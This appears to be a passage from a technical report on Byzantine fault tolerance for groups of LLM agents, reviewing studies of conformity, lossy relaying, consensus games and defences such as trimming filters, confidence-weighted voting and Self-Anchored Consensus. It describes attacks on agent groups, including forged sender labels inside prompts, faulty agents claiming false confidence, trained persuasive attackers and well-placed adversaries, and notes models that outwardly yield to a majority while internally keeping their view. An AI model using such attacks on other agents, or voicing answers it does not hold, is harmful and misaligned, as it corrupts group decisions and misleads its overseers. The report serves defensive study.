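LLM agents also switch answers for other reasons. Hao and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions. On the questions where the copies disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers. Simply counting changes after a debate would therefore overstate how much the agents influence each other.

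Of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration, 29% changed to another agent's answer when the agent saw the others' choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested a harder case, in which seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Twelve open-weight models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first.

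Some of these agents may not have been convinced. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), three of four models that gave in to a wrong majority still represented their original premise in their internal activations. The other agents see only the answer, so they can't tell whether an agent was persuaded or just went along.

Under the theorem, an agent that departs from the protocol counts as faulty, even if it was persuaded to do so. If the models decide when to switch answers, one persuasive adversary can push the number of faults above f, so the bound is too lax.

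The remedy is to have a program count the votes and apply the protocol's thresholds, while the model supplies only the starting answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* raises another objection, that classical fault tolerance assumes deterministic agents while LLM outputs are random. The remedy also deals with this, because the program can follow the protocol exactly whatever answer the model gives it.

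The program can't protect the starting answers, however. If the agents debate first and then run Byzantine agreement on their final answers, an adversary can persuade honest agents to adopt an answer during the debate, and the protocol will then make them agree on it. Validity refers only to the inputs at the start of the protocol, so the bound doesn't apply to anything earlier. Collecting all the answers before any agent reads a message would prevent this and other new mistakes, but it would also prevent corrections.

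### Models as relays

Dolev assumed that an honest relay forwards a value unaltered and records which neighbour sent it. An LLM that summarises what it has read can't be relied on to do either.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested chains of six relays. Each model received a message based on a brief of twelve facts and rewrote it for the next. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61–82%.

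Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along some of the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83–100% of them, depending on the format. The relays that passed it on behaved correctly by Dolev's standard, because a relay is supposed to copy the message it receives even when the message is false.

Even 97.3% falls short of what the theorem assumes. Suppose three separate paths connect two agents, and an adversary controls a relay on one of them. With f = 1, the receiver needs two matching copies, so both of the other paths must deliver the fact intact. If each of those paths independently loses the fact 2.7% of the time, the receiver fails to get two good copies about 5% of the time.

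The strong model also had explicit instructions to pass everything on. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a chain of 15 agents and found that the reported accuracy vanished without the instruction to be accurate. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested handovers of rules that agents first had to work out for themselves. All six models lost some of this knowledge, mostly when they summarised a summary.

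Identifying the sender is a separate problem. The program that assembles a prompt can identify which agent's output it is adding, but the model receives only text. A message from agent 5 can include a line that looks like the start of a message from agent 4. In the two teams of three, agent 2 rejected a forged route because it recorded for itself who had delivered the copy. A model can't make that check by reading its prompt, where the real and forged labels are both text.

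Group labels can affect whether a model adopts a wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to a blue group, without explaining what the groups meant. The models adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when it came from "blue" participants, and in 4.2% when it came from "green" ones. An attacker who can forge such labels could therefore make a false answer more persuasive.

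Developers have tried to separate instructions from data by giving models structured inputs or training them to prioritize some sources. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

Relaying and sender labels therefore belong in code. The program can store each message with its true sender and route, forward the original text, and look for f + 1 independent copies. The model reads only the message the program accepts. This satisfies Dolev's assumptions, and the extra copies use no tokens because they never enter a prompt. If models relay messages themselves, the bound is too low, because every honest agent that garbles a message adds a fault.

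### Agreement on a false answer

Byzantine agreement allows, and sometimes requires, honest agents to agree on a falsehood. In Lincoln and Rushby's specification, if a faulty processor sends the same wrong value to everyone, every honest processor must record that wrong value. This keeps an aircraft's computers consistent with each other, but it is less useful when a group is trying to answer a question correctly.

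LLM groups sometimes agree on wrong answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. If nine judges as accurate as these had erred independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 10,000 cases. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found that groups of some small models confidently agreed on false claims.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can be a better check on reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. But on four of 198 science problems, all the models agreed on a wrong answer because they shared a convention or assumption. A method that looks for disagreement can't detect such errors.

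A wrong consensus can also return after someone corrects it. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) modelled 16 shared records, 14 of them wrong. In each ordinary update, one record takes the majority value of three randomly chosen records. Before these updates resume, a checker corrects randomly chosen records and may choose the same one more than once. On average, nine checks are enough to make most of the records correct, but a 95% chance of lasting recovery requires 23. If a program can read the correct value once and write it to all 16 records, a single look-up is enough.

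That requires a source of truth outside the group. The Byzantine generals had none, because a lieutenant couldn't test whether "attack" was the commander's real order and had to rely on what others reported. LLM agents can often test an answer directly by running a program against tests, checking a formal proof by computer, or substituting a solution into an equation. In the treasure chest problem, any agent can check the total of 595 gems against the question, no matter how many others answered 225.

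In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote did poorly because when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a perfect checker choosing among the models' answers could have reached that accuracy, although few legal questions can be checked mechanically.

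When agents can check an answer, the classical bound is too strict. A correct answer that anyone can verify works much like a signed message, because a faulty relay can withhold it but can't replace it with a false one undetected. If one honest agent finds the answer, connectivity f + 1 is enough to get it to all the others, and n no longer has to be more than 3f.

This helps to explain results that seem to defy the theorem. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy on mathematics and safety tasks with 85.7% of the agents faulty, or six in seven. In a group of seven, that leaves one honest agent, which has no other honest agent to disagree with. Answering correctly is a different goal from reaching agreement, and an agent can use the question itself as evidence for the right answer.

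Each agent has to run the check itself, since a faulty agent could falsely report that an answer passed. Checking also doesn't ensure agreement when there is more than one correct answer. Two different programs can pass the same tests, so honest agents may disagree about which one to use. If they must all use the same one, they still need an agreement protocol.

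## Do LLM agents agree where the theorems say they can?

LLM agents given only a prompt to agree often fail to do so, even where the theorems guarantee that a suitable protocol would succeed. Two teams tested this in 2026 by asking groups of agents to settle on a single whole number. Both used small models, far behind the best of late 2026, but tests with newer models have found some of the same problems.

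### Choosing a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, read the proposals it received, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if it ended by vote, the honest agents all held the same number, and one of them had started with that number.

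With no faulty agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate depended on the model, the size of the group and the wording of the prompt.

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Four agents, both models | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention traitors | 75.4% |
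| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns that there may be traitors | 59.1% |

Berdoz and colleagues report 25 runs for each combination of model, group size and prompt. That makes 300 runs, not 600, so it is unclear how many runs each percentage is based on.

When no agent is faulty, a simple protocol would have succeeded every time in one round, with each agent sending its starting number to everyone and then adopting the smallest number in the group. The theorem guarantees that a protocol exists, but the agents still have to run it. These agents were only told to look at what most of the others were proposing and help the group agree. Most of the starting numbers are different, so there is usually no majority to join at first. One agent might move to the middle of the range while another copies a neighbour, and neither knows what the other will do.

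The warning about traitors did harm even though there were no traitors. Without it, the Qwen3-14B groups also finished in about half the time. An honest agent in a classical protocol takes the same steps whether or not it suspects anyone, but a prompted agent can become more cautious.

### Stalling and corruption

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. A faulty agent could propose anything, but it had to send the same message to everyone. Agreement collapsed with even one faulty agent. The groups rarely settled on a corrupted value. Most failed runs instead reached the 50-round limit.

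An agreement protocol exists for each of these groups. The faulty agents couldn't equivocate, so n only has to exceed 2f, and twelve agents with four faulty ones meet that condition.

The game required the final number to be some honest agent's starting number. With 51 possible numbers, n > 3f isn't enough for any protocol to guarantee that. Suppose nine agents start with nine different numbers, and one of them is faulty but behaves exactly like an honest agent. Whichever number the group picks might be the faulty agent's. This can explain a corrupted result but not a stall, since a protocol can still make the honest agents finish and agree on something.

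The stopping rule probably contributed to the stalls. Faulty agents counted towards the total used to set the vote threshold, and their instructions told them that voting to continue was usually best. With one faulty agent, six of the nine agents must vote to stop, so the game can end even if two honest agents don't. With three or four faulty agents, the threshold is eight votes, so if the faulty agents vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

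The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. According to one line, all agents had to propose the same value to win, but another line required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while a faulty agent disagreed. The simulator counted every timeout as a failure, even if the honest agents already held the same number. Lamport and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it always ends after f + 1 rounds, without a vote on when to stop.

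Stalling is usually less dangerous than corruption, because a program can detect a timeout and switch to a default answer or ask a person, whereas a corrupted agreement looks like a valid one. But if a single faulty agent can stall the group, it can block every decision. Stalled runs also use many messages. Nine agents that all message each other for 50 rounds send 3,600.

Berdoz and colleagues tested one adversarial strategy, whose stated goal was to prevent agreement, so their results don't show that LLM groups resist corruption. Faulty agents that tried to steer the group to a particular number might have prevented agreement less often but corrupted the outcome more.

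### Filtering the proposals

Anand and Pappas used a simpler game, with a fixed number of rounds and no vote on stopping. The honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number at the end, whatever it was. The graph was complete, and the 15 honest agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. With that many honest agents, n is at least 3f + 1 for up to seven faulty ones.

Agreement still failed well inside that limit, and it became less likely as Anand and Pappas added faulty agents. They then used a trimming filter, a program that discarded the f highest and f lowest proposals before an agent read them. The filter raised the rate of agreement to about 100%, although the convergence proofs for averaging rules don't cover this setup, because the model still chose its own next number.

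They repeated the test at three temperatures, where a higher temperature makes a model's output more random. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

| Temperature | No faulty agents | Two faulty | Two faulty, filtered | Four faulty | Four faulty, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

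Ten trials are too few to make the individual figures reliable. At temperature 0.5, for instance, agreement appears more common with four faulty agents than with two. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. But the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is too consistent to be noise. The main comparison, which used 30 trials for each number of faulty agents, showed the same difference.

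More rounds didn't help the agents agree. With six or nine faulty agents and no filter, agreement was at most 10% whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how many agents are faulty. Anand and Pappas therefore set the filter for six faulty agents when there were actually none, two or four. All 30 filtered trials ended in agreement, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of the unfiltered trials, respectively. The filter helps even when no agents are faulty because discarding six proposals from each end in a group of 15 leaves each agent with only the two or three middle ones. All the agents then read nearly the same short list, so they have much less to disagree about.

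The filter also kept working when there were more than seven faulty agents. Anand and Pappas point out that exceeding the bound means only that some adversary could prevent agreement. They told their faulty agents to push towards the top or bottom of the range, and the filter removes values at those extremes. An attacker that proposed numbers inside the honest range could get past the filter.

A second reason is that the faulty agents broadcast their proposals, so here too they couldn't equivocate and n > 2f was enough. With 15 honest agents, that condition holds for up to 14 faulty ones. So the bound this experiment exceeded applies to a stronger kind of attacker than the one it tested.

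Anand and Pappas also tested a dense but incomplete graph. They checked that it meets the exact condition for filtering with up to four faulty agents but not with five. Agreement was high with up to four and fell beyond that, as the theory would suggest, but the unfiltered agents did nearly as well as the filtered ones. Anand and Pappas suggest that a filter adds less when the graph is already robust. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter made a large difference on a complete graph, and no graph with the same number of agents is more robust. Perhaps agents with fewer neighbours do better because they read fewer extreme proposals, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes.

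A filter also helps less against a better attacker. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents and one faulty agent on a complete graph. The honest agents agreed in 46% of games without an attack and in 14% against a trained attacker. With a trimming filter, they agreed in 23% of games against that same attacker.

### Larger groups and newer models

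Even without faulty agents, agreement gets harder as groups grow. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed agents on sparse graphs and let them exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, enough for information to cross the graph and come back. Each agent then had to announce 0 or 1, and the group succeeded if all the answers matched. In groups of 4 to 16 agents, the ten models' success rates ranged from 67% to 100%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 85% in these groups to nearly zero with 100 agents.

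The agents in this task had no starting values, so there was no validity condition to meet. A rule of always answering 0 would have solved it in a group of any size, without any messages. The agents lacked a rule that they all knew in advance. When Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts from AgentsNet's tasks, they found that some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. Other agents followed their own strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the graph.

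De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly models follow a majority. Their agents chose between two equally good options. One agent at a time read everyone else's current choice and could change its own. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first option's lead as a fraction of the group, and β is the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority. If the group is split 60–40, m is 0.2. An agent then joins the majority 60% of the time when β = 1 and 83% of the time when β = 4.

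A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a critical size beyond which its groups are very unlikely to agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

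*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the limit to perception. Agents read a strong majority correctly in groups of any size, but they get worse at noticing a weak one as the group grows, whereas a program that counts votes can always tell 51 from 49. The decline matters because a group that starts at random usually has only a weak majority.

All these models are now old. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a much newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each game, 36 agents on a sparse graph chose red or blue. Every agent earned something if the whole group agreed, but half earned a little more for red and the other half for blue. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, or 72%. Six older open models agreed in 7.6% of theirs, although some conditions differed.

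The newer model's results depended heavily on the graph.

| Graph of 36 agents | Agreement, seeing neighbours' colours only | Agreement, also messaging neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment (a few agents have many links) | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Small world (neighbourhoods with random shortcuts) | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Connected caveman (nine groups of four in a ring) | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

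The caveman graph has the same weakness as the two groups of four on which the trimming filter fails. No agent has more than one link outside its own group, so an agent that adopts the majority colour among its neighbours stays with its group's colour. The theorem requires only a connected graph when no agents are faulty, and the caveman graph is connected. When the agents can send messages, they could pass everyone's preference around the ring and apply a common rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of this without being told to, by telling its neighbours about colours further away, but it still failed in 12 of the 30 games.

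Capable models may not converge if nobody asks them to. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave four agents from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families different facts about a staffing problem. Over ten rounds, they estimated how many workers three roles needed, knowing that the group's median would be the decision. Their final estimates were within one worker of each other in 223 of 240 runs when they shared explanations along with their numbers, and in 21 when they shared only the numbers. In a harder task, where six agents had to spot a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, estimates were this close in 100 runs with explanations and 38 with only numbers.

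Restricting messages to a fixed format protects agents from malicious instructions, but Gao's results suggest that it can also make informal agreement much rarer. An agreement protocol avoids this problem because it needs only the values.

The position of a faulty agent also matters more in these groups than in the theorem. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated thousands of agents that meet in pairs and try to use the same word. They modelled the agents' choices on four older models. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest graphs, which had four links per agent.

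Passaro and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a word and added agents that always used a different one. On the graph with the most uneven links, overturning the convention typically took 3% of the agents if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. Dolev's f is a single number because the protocol has to work for the worst placement. A group without a protocol has no such number, and a test with randomly placed attackers can make it look about five times as resistant as it is to attackers in the best-connected positions.

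### Telling agents about the graph

Agents may behave differently just because they know that they can't see everything. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents, each a different model, play the game Stag Hunt. In each round, every agent broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. Choosing stag earns an agent 10 if all four choose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always earns 3.

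Some trials limited which messages agents could read. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words, and in a star, everyone except the hub saw only the hub's. All the agents were honest. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag, over 20 trials of five rounds each.

| Who can read whom | Agents told about the restriction | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 70% | 100% |
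| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing messages did little harm and that most of the harm came from how agents reasoned about what they couldn't see. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the agents in the last column also weren't told how many players there were. That change may explain why cooperation rose from 70% to 100% even when everyone could read everything. But it can't easily explain why agents who knew about the ring did so much worse than agents on the complete graph.

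Agents that run Dolev's protocols need the same connectivity whether or not they know the communication graph. Prompted agents can also react to a description of the graph, so a framework that adds one to the prompt can change the outcome without changing any links.

El Mir and colleagues also tested a faulty agent that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The full reward requires all four agents to hunt stag, so the 0% success rate in these trials follows from the rules and is not a finding about LLMs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) varied how many agents had to hunt stag, and corrupted agents did much more damage in some of the stricter settings.

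The honest agents could still have agreed with each other by all switching to hare, which would have earned them 3 each per round. In the first round, 98% of their choices were stag, and after they had seen the betrayal, 43% still were. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept returning to stag. The models that switched earned 2.42 per round on average, and the others 0.45. Four agents that can all read each other are enough to tolerate one fault, but these honest agents responded differently to the same evidence and stayed divided.

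With a faulty agent present, honest agents in a star chose stag 13% of the time when the faulty agent was the hub and 28% when it wasn't, compared with 50% when everyone could read everyone. El Mir and colleagues take this as a sign that the star makes the attack worse. However, agents who knew they were in a star chose stag only 24% of the time even with no faulty agent. Choosing stag also earns nothing when one player always hunts hare, so the honest agents earned more in the star (2.6 per round with a faulty hub and 2.2 with an honest one) than when everyone could read everyone (1.5).

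## Can filtering neighbours' answers keep honest agents correct?

Filtering can keep honest agents correct when their models can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So far it has worked mainly against attackers whose answers are easy to reject. Agents answering a mathematics question can judge the answer itself, whereas agents that only have to agree on a number can only compare proposals with one another. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 turn that judgement of the answer into a score, which comes from the agent that wrote the answer in one design, a separate panel in another, and each agent that reads the answer in the third.

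### Confidence-weighted voting

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, let confident agents outvote unsure ones. Their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a neighbour whose score is higher than its own.
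3. The group's answer is the one whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one example, six agents, each with a confidence of 0.005, calculate that a carnival visitor saves $18 by buying a ride bracelet. The seventh, with a confidence of 0.656, correctly calculates $6, and its answer is chosen.

In the simpler version, the model states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues tested both on groups of seven agents, one honest and six "Byzantine", using ten questions per task. The safety task tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they adopted each other's answers.

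| Graph | Classifier, both tasks | Stated confidence, mathematics | Stated confidence, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14% → 100% | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% |
| Star, honest hub | 14% → 100% | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% |
| Random | 14% → 57% | 64% → 91% | 24% → 23% |
| Layered | 14% → 57% | 66% → 79% | 30% → 36% |
| Tree | 14% → 57% | 59% → 73% | 20% → 9% |
| Chain | 14% → 43% | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% |
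| Star, faulty hub | 14% → 29% | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% |

These results don't show that a group can tolerate six attackers. According to the appendix by Zheng and colleagues, the "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models. In the stated-confidence tests they were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which received the same prompts as the honest GPT-4o-mini agent, including a request to assess their confidence honestly. In this report's terms they were mistaken agents, and they often answered correctly. The complete graph started at 70% accuracy in mathematics, so the six agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also picked questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly.

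The classifier results match what would happen if the honest agent convinced all its neighbours and nobody else. Accuracy starts at 14%, or one agent in seven, and ends at seven, four, three or two agents in seven, depending on the graph. In a chain, for example, an inner agent has two neighbours, so three agents end up right. The group's answer was still correct on every graph because the final vote compares the confidence of all the agents. The vote therefore needs a trusted program to collect their answers.

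Stated confidence worked badly on the safety questions. Accuracy on the complete graph rose only from 26% to 30% under CP-WBFT, but from 27% to 74% in a pilot test with the same models and questions and no confidence scores. The prompt may be part of the reason, because on these questions the model was asked to rate how sure it was that it *should* answer, rather than how likely its response was to be right.

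### A panel of evaluators

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, give the scoring to a separate group of agents, the evaluators. In their design, DecentLLMs, each worker answers the question without reading the other workers' answers and sends its answer to every evaluator. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency and whether the answer contains invented facts. The evaluators then exchange their scores, combine them, and choose the answer with the highest combined score.

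Workers and evaluators send their messages with a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation, so all honest evaluators get the same scores and choose the same answer. Unlike CP-WBFT, this is a proper agreement protocol. It assumes synchronous rounds, signed messages and an honest majority in each group.

DecentLLMs treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space. It combines these points by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move the median much less than they would move an average.

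Jo and Park tested this with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of faulty ones. The faulty evaluators gave full marks to a faulty worker and zero to everyone else. The panel chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose the faulty worker's answer. Jo and Park's stated limit for 15 evaluators is six, so the failure was expected, even though eight of the 15 were honest. In five dimensions, seven identical sets of scores can keep the geometric median close to them unless the eight honest sets lie in almost the same direction from them. Taking the ordinary median of each answer's total score is simpler and would have worked here. The two best answers, both correct, would have scored 66 out of 100, and the faulty worker's answer would have scored 39.

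Scoring errors are a bigger problem. In the same example, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83, while a correct one got 56. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators' scores were unreliable. The faulty workers were also easy to spot, because Jo and Park simulated them by inserting advertisements into normal answers and changing numbers at random.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right on 71. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two older kinds of system, in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They got these two figures by assuming that the leader's proposal ranks about a third or halfway down the list of scored answers, without running the older systems. The comparison therefore shows only that top-scoring answers are right more often than middling ones. The evaluators included models much stronger than the workers, such as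 Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and might have done better by answering the questions themselves.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues object that a faulty agent can lie about its confidence, and that DecentLLMs needs links between all workers and all evaluators. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores what it reads and does not share its scores.

Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for T rounds:

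1. Send its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Score each neighbour's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results.
3. Find the answers that score below its own, and discard the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. Read the remaining answers with their scores, revise its own answer or keep it, and score the result.

This filter works like the trimming filter, but it ranks answers by score instead of by numerical value and trims only from the bottom. Suppose F = 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. It discards the three lowest. If it had scored its own answer 0.25, it would have discarded only the 0.2. Unsure agents therefore read nearly every answer, while confident agents can discard up to F of them, whether or not their confidence is justified.

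Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) model calls: one per agent for the first answer, then one for scoring and one for revising in each round. Seven agents over six rounds make 91 calls, or 49 without scoring. The count assumes an agent scores all its neighbours in a single call, but the scoring prompt in the appendix handles one answer at a time. If each score took its own call, the complete graph would need about 350 calls. Even with a single scoring call, an agent with more neighbours has more text to read.

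### Testing the two filters against each other

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT. In most tests, the seven agents were four copies of a strong model, two copies of a weaker one and one attacker. They set F = 3, counting the weak agents as faulty along with the attacker. But the "honest majority" they report is the majority answer of all six agents that followed the protocol, including the weak ones.

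They used up to three kinds of graph: the complete graph, the 18-link graph that reaches the same robustness with the fewest links, and random graphs. Each range below covers the graphs used for that task. The last row had three attackers and no weak agents.

| Task | Strong model | Strong agents before communicating | Honest majority, SAC | Honest majority, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 77–81% | 78–79% | 38–49% |
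| MATH-500 (500 problems) | Qwen3-4B | 68–69% | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83–85% | 77–83% | 17–27% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.3% | 10% |

SAC did far better than CP-WBFT on every task, but it mostly preserved the accuracy of the strong agents' first answers rather than improving on it. On the 100 MATH problems, the group needed at least 91 calls to match what one strong agent achieved with a single call. The extra calls can still be worthwhile, because in practice nobody may know which agents are strong.

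The best evidence that SAC improves answers comes from MATH-500, the largest of these tests. The strong agents' accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, and the weak agents' rose from 42–44% to 55–60%.

On HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, communicating made the honest agents less accurate. The four honest agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, solved every problem on their own. Four is a majority of seven, so a vote on the first answers would have been right every time and needed only seven calls. After six rounds of SAC, the honest agents were right on 93.3% of problems. Connectivity can't explain the loss on the complete graph, because each honest agent had only three attackers among its neighbours and could discard all three. The scoring or the revising must have gone wrong.

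More rounds don't steadily improve accuracy either. On the commonsense questions, the strong agents' accuracy on the 18-link graph fell from 83% to 68% after one round and then moved between 72% and 79%. With only 30 questions, much of that movement may be noise.

### How hard were the attackers to resist?

The attackers in these tests replayed a weak model's answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Under CP-WBFT, agents adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour, so this attack targets the method's weakest point, and one attacker is enough for it to work. On 30 MATH problems with the complete graph, CP-WBFT's honest majority was right 37% of the time with one attacker and two weak agents, and 60% with three attackers and no weak agents.

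SAC ignores claimed confidence, so that part of the attack has no effect on it. The other part, giving an answer to another question, is weak because an agent that solves the problem will usually notice the mismatch. The comparison therefore shows that self-reported confidence is unsafe when agents may lie, but not that SAC can resist an attacker that argues well. It also doesn't test CP-WBFT's classifier version, where an attacker can't simply claim a high score as long as a trusted operator runs every model and reads its activations.

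Ju and colleagues tested both filters against a stronger attacker, which they trained to argue persuasively for a chosen wrong answer. Three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B and the attacker debated 400 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy.

| Defence | No attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| CP-WBFT | 68% | 32% |
| SAC | 68% | 37% |
| Trimming filter (W-MSR), adapted to debate | 68% | 46% |
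| Honest agents trained to resist persuasion | 71% | 69% |

SAC recovered only 12 of the 44 points lost to the attacker. The attacker hadn't trained against any of these defences, so one that had might do more damage. Training the honest agents worked much better than filtering messages, and it also protected them from another team's attacker. This suggests that making agents harder to mislead helps a group more than improving the rule for discarding messages.

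SAC also depends on some answers being better than others. In the number game that Ju and colleagues used, honest agents could agree on any number, so no proposal was more correct than another and the scores carried little information. When there was no attack, SAC lowered the rate of agreement in this game from 46% to 25%.

### Three faults among seven agents

Seven agents are too few for F = 3 under the classical bound, which requires ten. Part of the explanation is that the attackers sent every neighbour the same answer. Without equivocation, 2F + 1 = 7 agents are enough on a complete graph. But the local broadcast theorem also requires each agent to have 2F = 6 neighbours, and the outer agents of the 18-link graph have only four, so no protocol can guarantee agreement with three faults on that graph.

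SAC doesn't contradict this, because it has a different goal. It never requires the honest agents to agree, and they can use the question itself as evidence. If they could check answers perfectly, one correct answer would correct every honest agent it reached, no matter how many agents disagreed. But they check an answer by asking a language model whether it looks right, so the result has no guarantee like the one a theorem gives for agreement.

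### What the robustness condition proves

Lee and colleagues require the graph to be (F + 1)-robust, in the same sense as for numerical filters. They also assume that each reliable agent, meaning one that is neither mistaken nor adversarial, has at most F faulty neighbours. From this they derive two properties:

- Every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer.
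- After each agent discards up to F messages, there is still at least one agent from which information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate agents.

The property about scores holds for a reliable agent. Any answers that score below all the reliable ones must come from faulty neighbours, and the agent has at most F faulty neighbours, so the filter removes all of these answers. Robustness matters only because it gives each agent at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after filtering.

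Lee and colleagues state this property for every agent, but it can fail for a mistaken one. Suppose such an agent scores its own answer 0.2, an attacker's 0.3 and the reliable agents' answers 0.9. It discards only answers that score below its own, so it keeps the attacker's. The filter hasn't protected the agent, though the attacker's answer may do no harm because the agent also reads the better ones.

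Even for a reliable agent, the property depends on the answers' scores, not on whether they are correct. A persuasive wrong answer that scores 0.7 can survive if any reliable agent's answer scores 0.6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the one answer certain to remain may also come from a faulty neighbour.

The property about information reaching everyone has a more serious gap, because the agent that the information spreads from can be faulty. Suppose F = 3, and three of the four core agents in the 18-link graph are faulty and write wrong answers that score well. Each outer agent reads only the core, so it gets one reliable answer, from the fourth core agent, and can discard that answer if it scores below its own. The fourth core agent reads three reliable answers, from the outer agents, and can discard all three. In that case no reliable agent uses another reliable agent's answer, yet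 the property still holds because the faulty agents can reach everyone.

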